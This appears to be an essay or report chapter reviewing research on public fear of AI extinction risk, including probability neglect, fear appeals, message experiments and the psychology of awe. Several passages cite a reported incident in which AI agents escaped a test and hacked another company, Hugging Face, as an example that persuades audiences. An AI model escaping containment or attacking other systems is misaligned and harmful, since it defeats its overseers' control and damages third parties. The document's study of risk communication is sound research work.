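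When the probability was 99 times as high, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing money but less than one and a half times as much to avoid a shock. If the payments were proportional to the probability, someone who would pay $10 to avoid a 99% chance of a shock would pay only about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance.

Rottenstreich and Hsee argued that people pay less attention to probability when an outcome arouses strong emotion. But part of the difference they found between money and electric shocks may come from arithmetic rather than fear. People can easily work out that a 1% chance of losing $20 is worth about 20 cents, whereas a shock has no set price to multiply by 1%. A 1972 experiment avoided this problem by measuring physical signs of anxiety instead of asking for prices. People who were told that a shock was certain showed no more anxiety than people who were told that the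 chance was 50%, and the result was similar when the chance was as low as 5%.

Suppose Joan learns of a safety technique that persuades her to cut her estimate of the risk of extinction from 2% to 0.02%, a hundredfold drop. If she neglects probability, she will lie awake just as often. If bad news instead raised her estimate to 50%, her worry might hardly change either. Probability neglect can make people underreact to large risks as well as overreact to small ones.

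Neither case shows that Joan's estimate is wrong, because probability neglect affects how she uses it. But probability neglect can mislead pollsters. If someone answers "How great is the risk?" by reporting how bad the outcome feels, their answer may stay the same even if their estimate of the odds changes.

Worry can also change while estimates stay the same. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a study in which political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation but did not meaningfully change their views on when jobs would disappear. Because the rise in anxiety was slight, this is only weak evidence that fear does not affect estimates. The study was also about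 job loss, which people may find much easier to think about than extinction.

### Who fears advanced AI

Coelho and colleagues measured fear of the singularity with seven statements, such as "I fear for future generations if the technological singularity comes to reality". The average score was 3.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, a little above the midpoint. More fearful people expected more harm (a correlation of 0.51). This is some of the most direct evidence linking fear of superintelligent AI to judgments of its consequences.

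However, the statements about harm covered outcomes such as increased loneliness, and participants did not estimate the probability of extinction. The fear scale also included concern that AI would "become uncontrollable", which is partly a belief about what will happen. Some of the correlation may therefore come from asking about similar things twice.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model in which fear and other feelings influence people's expectations, which in turn influence their attitudes to AI. More fearful people had more negative attitudes in the raw data (−0.30), but fear had a positive total effect in the model (0.32). Such reversals can happen when two predictors overlap, and more fearful people also tended to have fewer positive feelings (−0.58). The positive effect is therefore a poor reason to think frightening people would make them like AI more. The model also assumes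 that fear comes before expectations, which a survey taken at one time can't establish.

Women were more afraid than men in this sample. A randomly chosen woman would report more fear than a randomly chosen man about 63% of the time. Castelo and Ward found a similar difference in perceived risk, with women rating AI in general about 7 points riskier than men did on a 100-point scale. But *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) found no significant relationship between gender and p(doom) among the 664 engineering students who gave an estimate. Women who choose engineering may differ from other women in their views of technology, or the gender gap may be wider for fear than for judged probability. A researcher could find out by asking the same people about both their fear and their probability estimates.

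Personality is linked to fear of AI more weakly and less specifically than some headlines suggest. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of 402 American adults, most of whom disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". The article appeared in March 2026, but Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano carried out the survey in June 2023, so it can't show what Americans thought after the events of summer 2026. Some participants had spent at least ten minutes talking to a chatbot just before they answered.

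Guingrich and Graziano's paper, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, reports that lonelier people and people higher in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. People who were more agreeable, socially confident or familiar with technology had more favourable views. The paper uses "p(doom)" to mean negative attitudes, such as the belief that AI is very bad, rather than a probability. The survey therefore doesn't show whether more neurotic people give higher estimates of the risk of extinction, or how much higher.

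*Attitudes towards AI* lists earlier findings that concern about AI was more common among women, older people, ethnic minorities and people with less education. It also lists findings that negative attitudes were associated with exposure to dystopian science fiction and with attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about being rejected or abandoned. Coelho and colleagues found no significant relationship between fear and either age or education, though a weak one could easily go undetected in their sample of 159.

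General theories of temperament can be poor predictors of who fears a particular harm. Castelo and Ward argued that conservatives are more sensitive to threats, and found that they saw more risk in driverless cars and medical AI. But by September 2026, YouGov found that liberals were much more worried about extinction than conservatives were. The public debate about superintelligence may have outweighed any difference in temperament, or the people who dislike driverless cars may not be the same people who fear extinction.

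### Why temperament doesn't settle the question

If anxious people give higher estimates of the risk from superintelligence, that alone doesn't justify dismissing their fear as a symptom of anxiety. Suppose anxious people put the risk of extinction at 10% on average and calm people put it at 1%. At least one group must be wrong, but the correlation doesn't show which. Anxious people may exaggerate the danger, and calm people may fail to take it seriously, just as they may put off seeing a doctor about a suspicious lump.

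Anyone who uses personality to discredit pessimists must accept the same argument about optimists. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* reports a study of 543 people that examined how the tendency to be overly optimistic about AI by neglecting its dangers relates to people's belief that they steer their own lives. A strong sense of control over one's life might well make people feel safer, as the appraisal theories predict, but it is not evidence about whether engineers can control a superintelligent system.

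The direction of causation is also unclear. Neuroticism is fairly stable through adult life, so fear of AI is unlikely to explain much of it. Loneliness changes more easily. Someone who loses her job to automation may become both lonelier and more hostile to AI, in which case neither feeling caused the other.

A person's temperament affects how much others can learn from the mere fact that they are worried. Suppose an anxious person would have an 80% chance of worrying about AI if the danger were serious and a 70% chance if it were not, while a calm person's chances would be 40% and 10%. An observer who initially thinks there is a 10% chance of serious danger should raise that to about 11% on learning that the anxious person is worried, or to about 31% on learning that the calm person is. The anxious person's worry is weak evidence because she would probably have worried anyway.

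That discount applies to her worry, not to her reasons. If she points out that AI agents escaped from a test and hacked another company, her listener can check whether it happened and decide how much it matters without taking her anxiety into account.

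## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Surveys show that people who fear advanced AI tend to expect more harm from it, but they don't show whether the fear or the expectation comes first. Researchers can learn more by choosing at random who reads a frightening message. A few teams have done this with messages about AI. Others have questioned the same people before and after an article, a video or a talk.

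### How fear appeals are supposed to work

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade by arousing fear, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. According to a widely used theory, the extended parallel process model, people who see one first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If they believe both, they act to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the threat is exaggerated. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of a driver who persuades himself that he can text safely.

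If this is right, warnings about superintelligence could easily backfire. A warning about tetanus can recommend a vaccine, but Joan, the garden-centre owner, can't protect herself from a superintelligent machine. She could write to her representative, though she may doubt it would help. A message that terrified her and gave her nothing to do might convince her that the subject was science fiction.

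Research on other dangers supports only part of the theory. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 papers. Strongly frightening messages that included information about what to do were more persuasive than milder messages, by 0.43 standard deviations on average. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the more frightening message would be more persuaded than one who saw the milder message about 62% of the time.

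Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, combined 158 comparisons involving 19,736 participants. Frightening messages had more effect on what people did or intended to do when the messages explained that the recommended action was effective. Telling people that they were capable of taking the action made no detectable difference.

Some messages had told people that the recommended action didn't work well. According to the theory, these messages should have provoked the most denial, but Bigsby and Albarracín found no sign that this information weakened a message. Their results give little support to the worry that a warning without a remedy will backfire. Critics disagree, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* recounts their argument that fear appeals trigger defensive reactions and work only in rare cases.

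Applied to superintelligence, the results suggest that a campaigner should spend more effort persuading Joan that regulation would work than persuading her that she can write a letter. But much of this research is about actions that protect the person who takes them, like getting a vaccine or using sunscreen. Joan's letter would protect her only if it helped to change the law.

Frightening messages also tend to change opinions more than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found larger effects on attitudes and how people processed information than on their intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. Its participants were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine after seeing a flipchart with a fear appeal than after seeing one without.

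### A frightening article and a hopeful one

In her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested the effect of fear in messages about AI. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article about how future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. One article covered only the risks, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The control group read none of the articles.

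The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among people who read the frightening article, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is roughly 27 people compared with 6. Readers of the frightening article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose "extremely low". Estimates of how likely such a catastrophe was within five and ten years differed between the groups in the same way.

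Roniger concluded that fear was the main reason the article worked. She had asked people how they felt while reading, and those who felt more fear tended to judge the risk as higher. Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which seems to have limited its effect.

But she randomised which article people read, not how afraid they felt, so readers may have become afraid because the article had already convinced them. The articles also gave readers different information, and people who have just learned about promising safety work have a reason to think the risk is lower, whatever their mood.

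All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. Readers were more likely to favour regulation if they were more fearful or if they thought it would be effective, and the hopeful article did more to convince them that it would be. This fits Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that a message works better when people believe in the remedy.

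The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Fear was associated with more support for a pause, and hope with less. Perhaps people see a pause as an emergency measure and regulation as a normal way to manage a useful product. A reader who believes safety work is going well has little reason to want a pause but may still want regulation. Both the frightening and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the risks in the following months.

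A commenter on Roniger's summary pointed out that she used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. A stronger experiment would use several frightening articles and several hopeful ones. Roniger says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical analyses. When a researcher examines many outcomes, a few differences will probably look real by chance. The rise in perceived risk is more convincing than her other results because it appeared on several related questions.

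### When more detail changes little

If people worry too little about superintelligence because they know too little about it, a fuller description should worry them more. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a randomised experiment from October 2025 in which 200 Americans read one-sentence definitions of 16 possible problems with AI. Another 203 read the same definitions followed by longer descriptions. In the longer description of superintelligence, readers were asked to imagine a billion cooperating machines, each smarter than the smartest human, and warned that losing control of them could end all life on Earth.

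People who read the longer descriptions were only 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But that average covers all 16 problems, and the description of superintelligence might have had a larger effect than the ones about plagiarism or low-quality content. With about 200 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small effect.

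This is compatible with Roniger's finding. Her control group read no article, while everyone in Travis M.'s study read at least a short definition, and the definition of superintelligence already mentioned possible harm to humanity. A brief warning may have most of the effect of a long one.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal study of about 570 people in four polls. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. Excluding a control argument, the arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points.

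In the first poll, by contrast, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Many of those who lowered them also said that the argument was fairly compelling. AI Impacts eventually suspected that the counterarguments printed under each argument were causing the drop. When the researchers removed these, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. The drop could be sensible, since a reader who learns of a good objection for the first time should lower her estimate. But it makes findings from one-sided articles hard to apply to public debate, where people also hear the objections.

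The control argument claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, though the researchers introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk. Some may have rated whether the music claim was true, but the result is still a reason to distrust ratings of how "compelling" an argument is.

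The argument that experts are worried was the least effective at raising estimates. A commenter on the study noted that this argument gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction. Participants' own estimates for extinction or disempowerment had a median of 11% and an average of 24%, so many may have found the experts' figure reassuring.

### Before and after a talk

In March 2026 about 180 people attended an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talked for about 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

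Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so these figures are not estimates of the risk if governments intervene.

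The median's 20-point rise, from 50% to 70%, overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few people near the middle could move the median by 20 points by changing their answers. The mean, calculated from the midpoints, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range.

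Even without a control group, the study gives good evidence that the event changed people's answers. Little else was likely to change their minds in about an hour, and if people had been equally likely to move up or down, a split of 29 to 6 would be very rare. But the study can't show why the answers changed. Some people may have found the arguments convincing, while others may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker they had come to hear. If Harvard had randomly sent half the audience to hear an equally confident critic, the researchers could have compared the effects of the two speakers.

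The study also can't show how a typical American would react. The respondents chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if some of them left because they found the talk unconvincing, the published rise is too large. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, though he and Kestin acknowledge the problems of self-selection and social pressure.

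The event had the most effect on people who knew the least about the subject. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered them. This pattern is consistent with people learning from the talk, since the experts had presumably heard the arguments before. But newcomers might also be easier to persuade of something false because they know fewer objections.

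People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had changed them. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but a persuasive talk in favour of a false claim could also make people more confident.

Earlier studies of this kind found similar changes. In 2023, *Paper Summary*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, described the group's surveys of 500 American and Dutch adults. Participants read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI, such as a television report on Stephen Hawking's warnings. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised estimates more than articles did. The study had no control group, and participants could easily have guessed its purpose because they answered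 the same question just before and after the warning. The researchers did not check how long the effect lasted.

Other researchers have asked people directly whether a message changed their minds. In a pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people read about catastrophic risks from AI for an average of three minutes, and 79% then said they were more concerned. That is much higher than the 20% who raised their estimates in AI Impacts' main poll. The texts and questions were different, but being asked about a change may also lead people to report one, even if they would have given the same answers before and after reading.

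### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to warnings about extinction, even persuasive ones, because the warnings might draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The objection applies a broader idea, that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about others.

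Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of catastrophic risk draws attention away from the harm AI already does. They ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about one topic, either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

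The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The "capability" question asked how likely people thought it was that AI would cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Someone could therefore give a higher answer because she now thought catastrophe was possible, without thinking it was likely. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.

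If the critics were right, the headlines about catastrophe should have lowered people's concern about present harms, such as bias and misinformation. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of those harms.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
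| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects existed, about three or four results would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they adjusted the P values. After the adjustment, the only result that supports the critics narrowly misses the threshold, and it did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger. The evidence counts against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms, though the second experiment leaves some doubt about whether it changes how serious they think those harms are.

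Participants could rate every harm highly, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. The public could stay just as worried about biased algorithms while lawmakers spent all their hearings on superintelligence. The experiments also tested only one brief set of headlines, so they can't show the effect of years of such coverage. The paper's title says that warnings about extinction "do not distract", but Hoes is more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones.

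Participants thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms, such as bias and job losses, than to cause catastrophe. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. Scope neglect might explain this, or participants may have rated the present harms so high on the ten-point scale that they had too little room to rate catastrophe much higher.

### Jobs, children and a real incident

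Campaigners may care less about people's estimates of the risk than about whether people will act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, to find which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

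Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's summary, this theme did worst in every demographic group, but the detailed results vary. For example, it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

People had to choose between messages, so the results show only how each message compares with the others. Even if all 18 messages made people more willing to act, one would rank last. A warning about extinction could therefore increase support for a pause compared with no message, as Roniger's frightening article did, and still do worse than a message about jobs.

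With only three messages per theme, a single badly worded message can also pull down the average. This happened to the mental health theme, whose score rose to about zero when the researchers excluded a message about an AI therapist making someone doubt what was real. The results also rely on participants' own reports of what would move them to act. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own risk of losing one with political action.

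Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, and they argue that campaigns about jobs and children could lead to safety rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They suggest that warnings about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of anything similar. Their survey did not test these explanations, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI.

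Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted moment by moment to a script about AI risk. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

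For the August groups, the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They report that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed future risks as scaremongering. Many were horrified, and most had not heard of the hack before. If most of the wider public had not heard of it either, the hack could have had little direct effect on national polls before the autumn.

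The groups can't show whether the hack persuaded people because it was evidence or because it made a catastrophe easier to picture. Participants in August mentioned films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the new script had brought up Hollywood. The researchers had also changed other parts of the script, and they did not randomly assign people to the two versions. The groups suggest that a real incident persuades people better than warnings from executives do, but a randomised experiment would have to confirm this.

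### Beliefs, feelings and policies

The studies measured different things, so a large effect in one and a small effect in another do not necessarily conflict.

| Study | Design | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roniger | Randomised, 1,200 people | Perceived risk and policy support | Frightening article raised perceived risk and support for a pause most; all articles raised support for regulation |
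| Hoes and Gilardi | Three randomised experiments, 10,800 people | Ratings of catastrophic and present harms | Catastrophe seemed more possible; no consistent fall in concern about present harms |
| Travis M. | Randomised, 403 people | Concern about 16 problems | Longer descriptions made no clear difference |
| AI Impacts | Before and after, main poll of 500 people | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | Average rise of about 1.3 points |
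| Trippenbach and colleagues | Forced choice between messages, 1,063 people | Which message would prompt action | Jobs highest, existential risk lowest |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after, 89 people, no control group | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | Mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Before and after, 500 people, no control group | Probability of extinction | Mean rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
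| Engagious | Focus groups, not randomised | Reactions to a script | A real incident seemed more persuasive than executives' warnings |

Most of these studies measured beliefs, and several found that a message can raise people's estimates of the risk, at least for a few minutes. There is less evidence on feelings. Roniger asked people how afraid they were, while Travis M. asked how "concerned" they were, a word that is as ambiguous here as it is in polls.

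Support for policies doesn't depend on believing that catastrophe is likely. In Engagious' first round, participants supported six safety measures, including a "kill switch" for AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Roniger's hopeful article raised perceived risk less than the frightening one did, but it raised support for regulation at least as much. Campaigners may not need to frighten people to win support for regulation, and strong support in a poll doesn't show that people expect a disaster.

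None of these studies shows that people's estimates became more accurate. The Harvard audience's average estimate rose, but that made it more accurate only if it had been too low before.

Researchers could test whether people respond sensibly to evidence by checking whether good arguments change their estimates more than irrelevant ones do. AI Impacts' poll came closest to such a test, and the irrelevant argument about music did about as well as many of the others. But the poll was informal, and people may disagree about which of the serious arguments are good.

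Researchers could also ask readers to forecast near-term events, such as whether an AI company will report another escape from a test within six months. Comparing the accuracy of people who had read a frightening article with that of a control group would provide evidence of whether the article had improved or worsened their judgment of AI, at least on short-term questions.

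## Awe at machines more capable than people

Most experiments with messages about AI have measured beliefs, concern or fear. A machine that outthinks people might also inspire awe, which may affect judgment differently from fear. Psychologists have studied awe mainly as a response to mountains, storms and the night sky, so applying their results to superintelligence involves a lot of guesswork.

### What counts as awe

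In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt proposed that awe has two essential features. A person perceives something vast, meaning much larger than herself or anything she normally experiences, and she needs to revise her understanding of the world to make sense of it. The Greater Good Science Center's *The Science of Awe* explains that the vastness doesn't have to be physical. A powerful leader or the theory of relativity can seem vast. Someone who walks into a surprise party has to revise her ideas about the evening, but she feels surprise rather than awe because the party isn't vast.

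Suppose Joan, who owns a garden centre, thinks of a computer as a fast clerk. She gives a chatbot the plans of her greenhouses, and it finds a fault in the heating that three engineers missed. She is merely impressed if she concludes that it is a very good clerk, but she is getting close to awe if she starts to wonder what such a machine might do in twenty years and realises that she has no idea.

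Keltner and Haidt suggested that awe has different flavours, depending on whether the person perceives threat, beauty, exceptional ability, virtue or a supernatural cause. Awe at superintelligence could plausibly combine threat and ability with a hint of the supernatural, since perhaps nobody would understand how the machine did what it did. Experiments have not confirmed that the flavours are distinct.

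Researchers usually measure awe by asking people about it. *The development of the Awe Experience Scale (AWE-S)* (Yaden, 2019) presents a questionnaire covering vastness, the need to revise one's understanding, feeling small, feeling connected, a changed sense of time, and bodily reactions such as chills.

People know superintelligence only as an idea, and ideas seldom inspire awe. In *Strengthened social ties in disasters* (2023), 486 people recalled an experience of awe and gave its source. Nature accounted for 343 of the answers and ideas for 13. Reading may not inspire much awe either. In *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects*, Graziosi, Chirico and colleagues (2026) asked 263 people to read a story about climbing either the Eiffel Tower or an ordinary tower. On a seven-point scale, awe averaged 2.76 after the Eiffel Tower story and 2.48 after the other,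 a difference that could be due to chance. An article about superintelligence may therefore inspire no awe in most readers, even if it overwhelms a few.

### When awe frightens

The word "awe" comes from Old English and Old Norse words for fear and dread. Psychologists call awe mixed with fear and a sense of powerlessness "threat-based awe". *Feeling awe can sometimes be awful* (Fradera, 2017) describes research on this kind of awe by Amie Gordon and her colleagues. In an experiment with 603 people, those who watched an ominous video of tornadoes reported lower well-being than those who watched a pleasant awe-inspiring video or a neutral one. Using measurements of heart rate and skin conductance, the researchers also linked threat-based awe to the part of the nervous system that prepares the body for danger.

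Gordon's data suggest that awe becomes threatening when people feel powerless, not just small. Someone who thinks about the size of the universe may feel small, but someone who imagines being trapped on the open ocean also feels helpless. Similarly, in a study of 116 people for a thesis on awe in architecture, Negami found that threat-based awe brought more fear and powerlessness than positive awe, though both made people feel smaller.

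The universe frightens some people too. *When Facing a Cosmic Perspective* (Braaten, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, describes two studies in which people watched videos of the vastness of the universe. In the first, 93% reported positive experiences and 68% negative ones, so at least 61% had both. Participants reported elevating experiences, such as awe (58%), and existential distress, such as feeling insignificant or vulnerable (46%). In the second study, an online experiment, the universe caused more distress than vast landscapes on Earth or a neutral video did. About half the participants felt more elevation than distress, and about half felt more distress than elevation.

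Braaten also looked for thoughts that might explain these reactions. Feeling small, needing to revise one's understanding, encountering the unknown and contemplating existence each helped to explain both the elevation and the distress. So if superintelligence made someone revise their whole understanding of the world, we couldn't infer from that alone whether they felt elevated or distressed.

A person may feel both terror and exhilaration at a machine more capable than people. *The Curious Case of Threat-Awe* (Chaudhury, Garg and Jiang, 2022) argues that threat-based awe is a mixed emotion, not a negative kind of awe. If so, some polls will not distinguish this emotion from milder mixed feelings. On Pew's question about concern and excitement, someone who is terrified and exhilarated would choose "equally both", and so would someone who feels a little of each.

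### Smaller and perhaps humbler

A smaller sense of self is one of the better-supported effects of awe. Graziosi and colleagues asked 188 people to write about an awe-inspiring natural scene, something they were proud of, or an ordinary recent event. Participants then rated how much they had felt the presence of something greater than themselves. The awe group averaged 5.07 out of 7, and the other two groups averaged about 3.2 and 4.0.

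*Small but still Significant* (Edwards, 2025) found in four within-subject experiments that awe made people feel smaller without making them feel insignificant. This may not hold for superintelligence. A hiker can feel tiny beside a mountain and still think her work matters, because the mountain doesn't do her work. A machine that did her work better than she could might well make her feel insignificant as well as small.

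Someone who feels small might also be readier to admit that she could be wrong. Racioppa (2022) tested links between awe and twelve measures of humility in a preregistered study of 268 people, who watched a video and did a writing task meant to produce positive or negative awe. Epistemic humility, which concerns the limits of one's knowledge, best predicted positive awe at the video. But humble people may be more easily awed, so this result doesn't show that awe makes people humble.

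Some evidence suggests that awe makes people think more carefully. In 2010 Vladas Griskevicius and his colleagues reported that people who felt awe were less easily persuaded by weak arguments. In another laboratory study, people who felt more awe were quicker to give up a problem-solving method they had learned but that worked badly. The Greater Good Science Center lists critical thinking and scepticism among the effects of awe, but warns that many findings in the field each come from a single study.

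The usual laboratory methods of producing awe may also do little to make people revise their understanding, which is the part of awe that matters most here. In one of Graziosi and colleagues' experiments, people watched a video of Yosemite National Park, a comic video of animals or an old interview about architecture. The Yosemite video scored far higher than the interview on vastness (5.11 against 3.50 out of 7), but only slightly higher on the need to revise one's understanding (3.71 against 3.41). Superintelligence would probably upset people's ideas without giving them anything vast to look at. If people's assumptions loosen because they have to revise their understanding, nature videos are a poor way to test for that effect.

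### Seeing intention behind events

People often feel awe at a god, and awe may in turn make them more likely to believe in one. Valdesolo and Graham (2014), in *Awe, Uncertainty, and Agency Detection*, proposed that awe makes people less able to tolerate uncertainty, which they reduce by seeing events as the work of someone with a purpose. The researchers showed people awe-inspiring scenes from the BBC series *Planet Earth* (Association for Psychological Science, *Experiencing Awe Increases Belief in the Supernatural*).

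Valdesolo and Graham ran five studies of 76 to 120 people each. In three, awe increased belief in the supernatural, such as the belief that a god or other force controls events. In the other two, people judged whether strings of numbers came from a human or a computer, and awe made them more likely to see human intention in random strings.

This finding has not held up well. If it were true, it would matter a great deal for superintelligence, because someone who looks for a purpose behind what she can't explain might easily find one in a machine. Graziosi and colleagues measured supernatural belief in four experiments. The table shows the average scores, with higher numbers for stronger belief.

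| How the researchers produced awe | People | Awe group | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of Yosemite | 625 | 4.75 | 4.69 (comic video), 4.60 (interview) |
| Writing about awe in nature | 570 | 5.30 | 5.32 (happy memory), 5.50 (morning routine) |
| Virtual flight from a building out to space | 91 | 5.05 | 4.70 (flight in reverse), 4.98 (white room) |
| The videos from Valdesolo and Graham's first study | 300 | 4.75 | 4.39 (comic video), 3.99 (interview) |

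In the first three experiments, the groups' scores were too close to show any effect. The flight in reverse produced about as much awe as the outward flight, so the white room is the better comparison there. The Yosemite video also did not lower people's tolerance for uncertainty or make them see more intention in strings of numbers. But participants in these experiments filled in a long series of questionnaires, and the awe may have worn off before they finished.

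The fourth experiment removed that problem by copying the original closely. The awe group scored higher on belief than people who watched the interview (p = 0.028), but not clearly higher than people who watched the comic video of animals (p = 0.29). The comic-video group felt the least awe, with a rating of 3.00 compared with 4.27 for the interview group, yet it scored higher on belief than the interview group, the opposite of what we would expect if awe causes belief. An earlier replication with 299 people on a college campus, in which Valdesolo himself took part, produced almost the same pattern.

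Awe may still have a small effect. The difference between the awe and comic-video groups was about 0.15 standard deviations, and with so few participants the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.4. But the original studies don't justify confidence that awe makes people see purposes everywhere.

There is evidence against another part of the explanation, which is that human minds are too quick to detect other beings, as when someone hears a rustle in the dark and assumes there is an intruder. Some psychologists think this is partly why people believe in gods. *I see moving people* (2026) tested the idea with moving dots that sometimes showed a person walking. When the researchers made the display harder to read, participants more often missed a person who was there, rather than seeing one who wasn't. Believers in the supernatural were no quicker to see people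 in the dots.

The effect of awe may depend on what people already believe. Scientific American's *How Awe Shapes Views of Science* describes two experiments in which an awe-inspiring video lowered belief in science among people who believed in God, but not among those who didn't. Perhaps awe makes people rely more on explanations they already trust. If so, it might strengthen the belief that AI is an unstoppable force in people who already hold it, but not in people who think of AI as a product.

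### Looser assumptions or a new god

These findings support two opposing predictions about how awe affects judgments of the risk from superintelligence. Awe could help people take an unfamiliar risk seriously. Joan may give a low estimate because she assumes that machines do what their owners want, and an experience that didn't fit her idea of machines might make her question this. But awe could also lower an estimate, by loosening the assumptions of her neighbour, who is certain that AI will kill everyone. If awe works this way, good arguments should change awed people's estimates more than other people's, in either direction, but bad arguments should not.

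Awe could instead lead people to treat the machine as a god, with unlimited power and a certain arrival. Neither follows from the definition of superintelligence. Even a superintelligent system could not do some tasks, such as forecasting the weather hour by hour a year ahead. It might achieve its goal another way, but people can assess that possibility only if someone proposes a specific method, rather than claiming that the system can do anything. The system's arrival is not certain either, because companies need money, chips and permission to build it.

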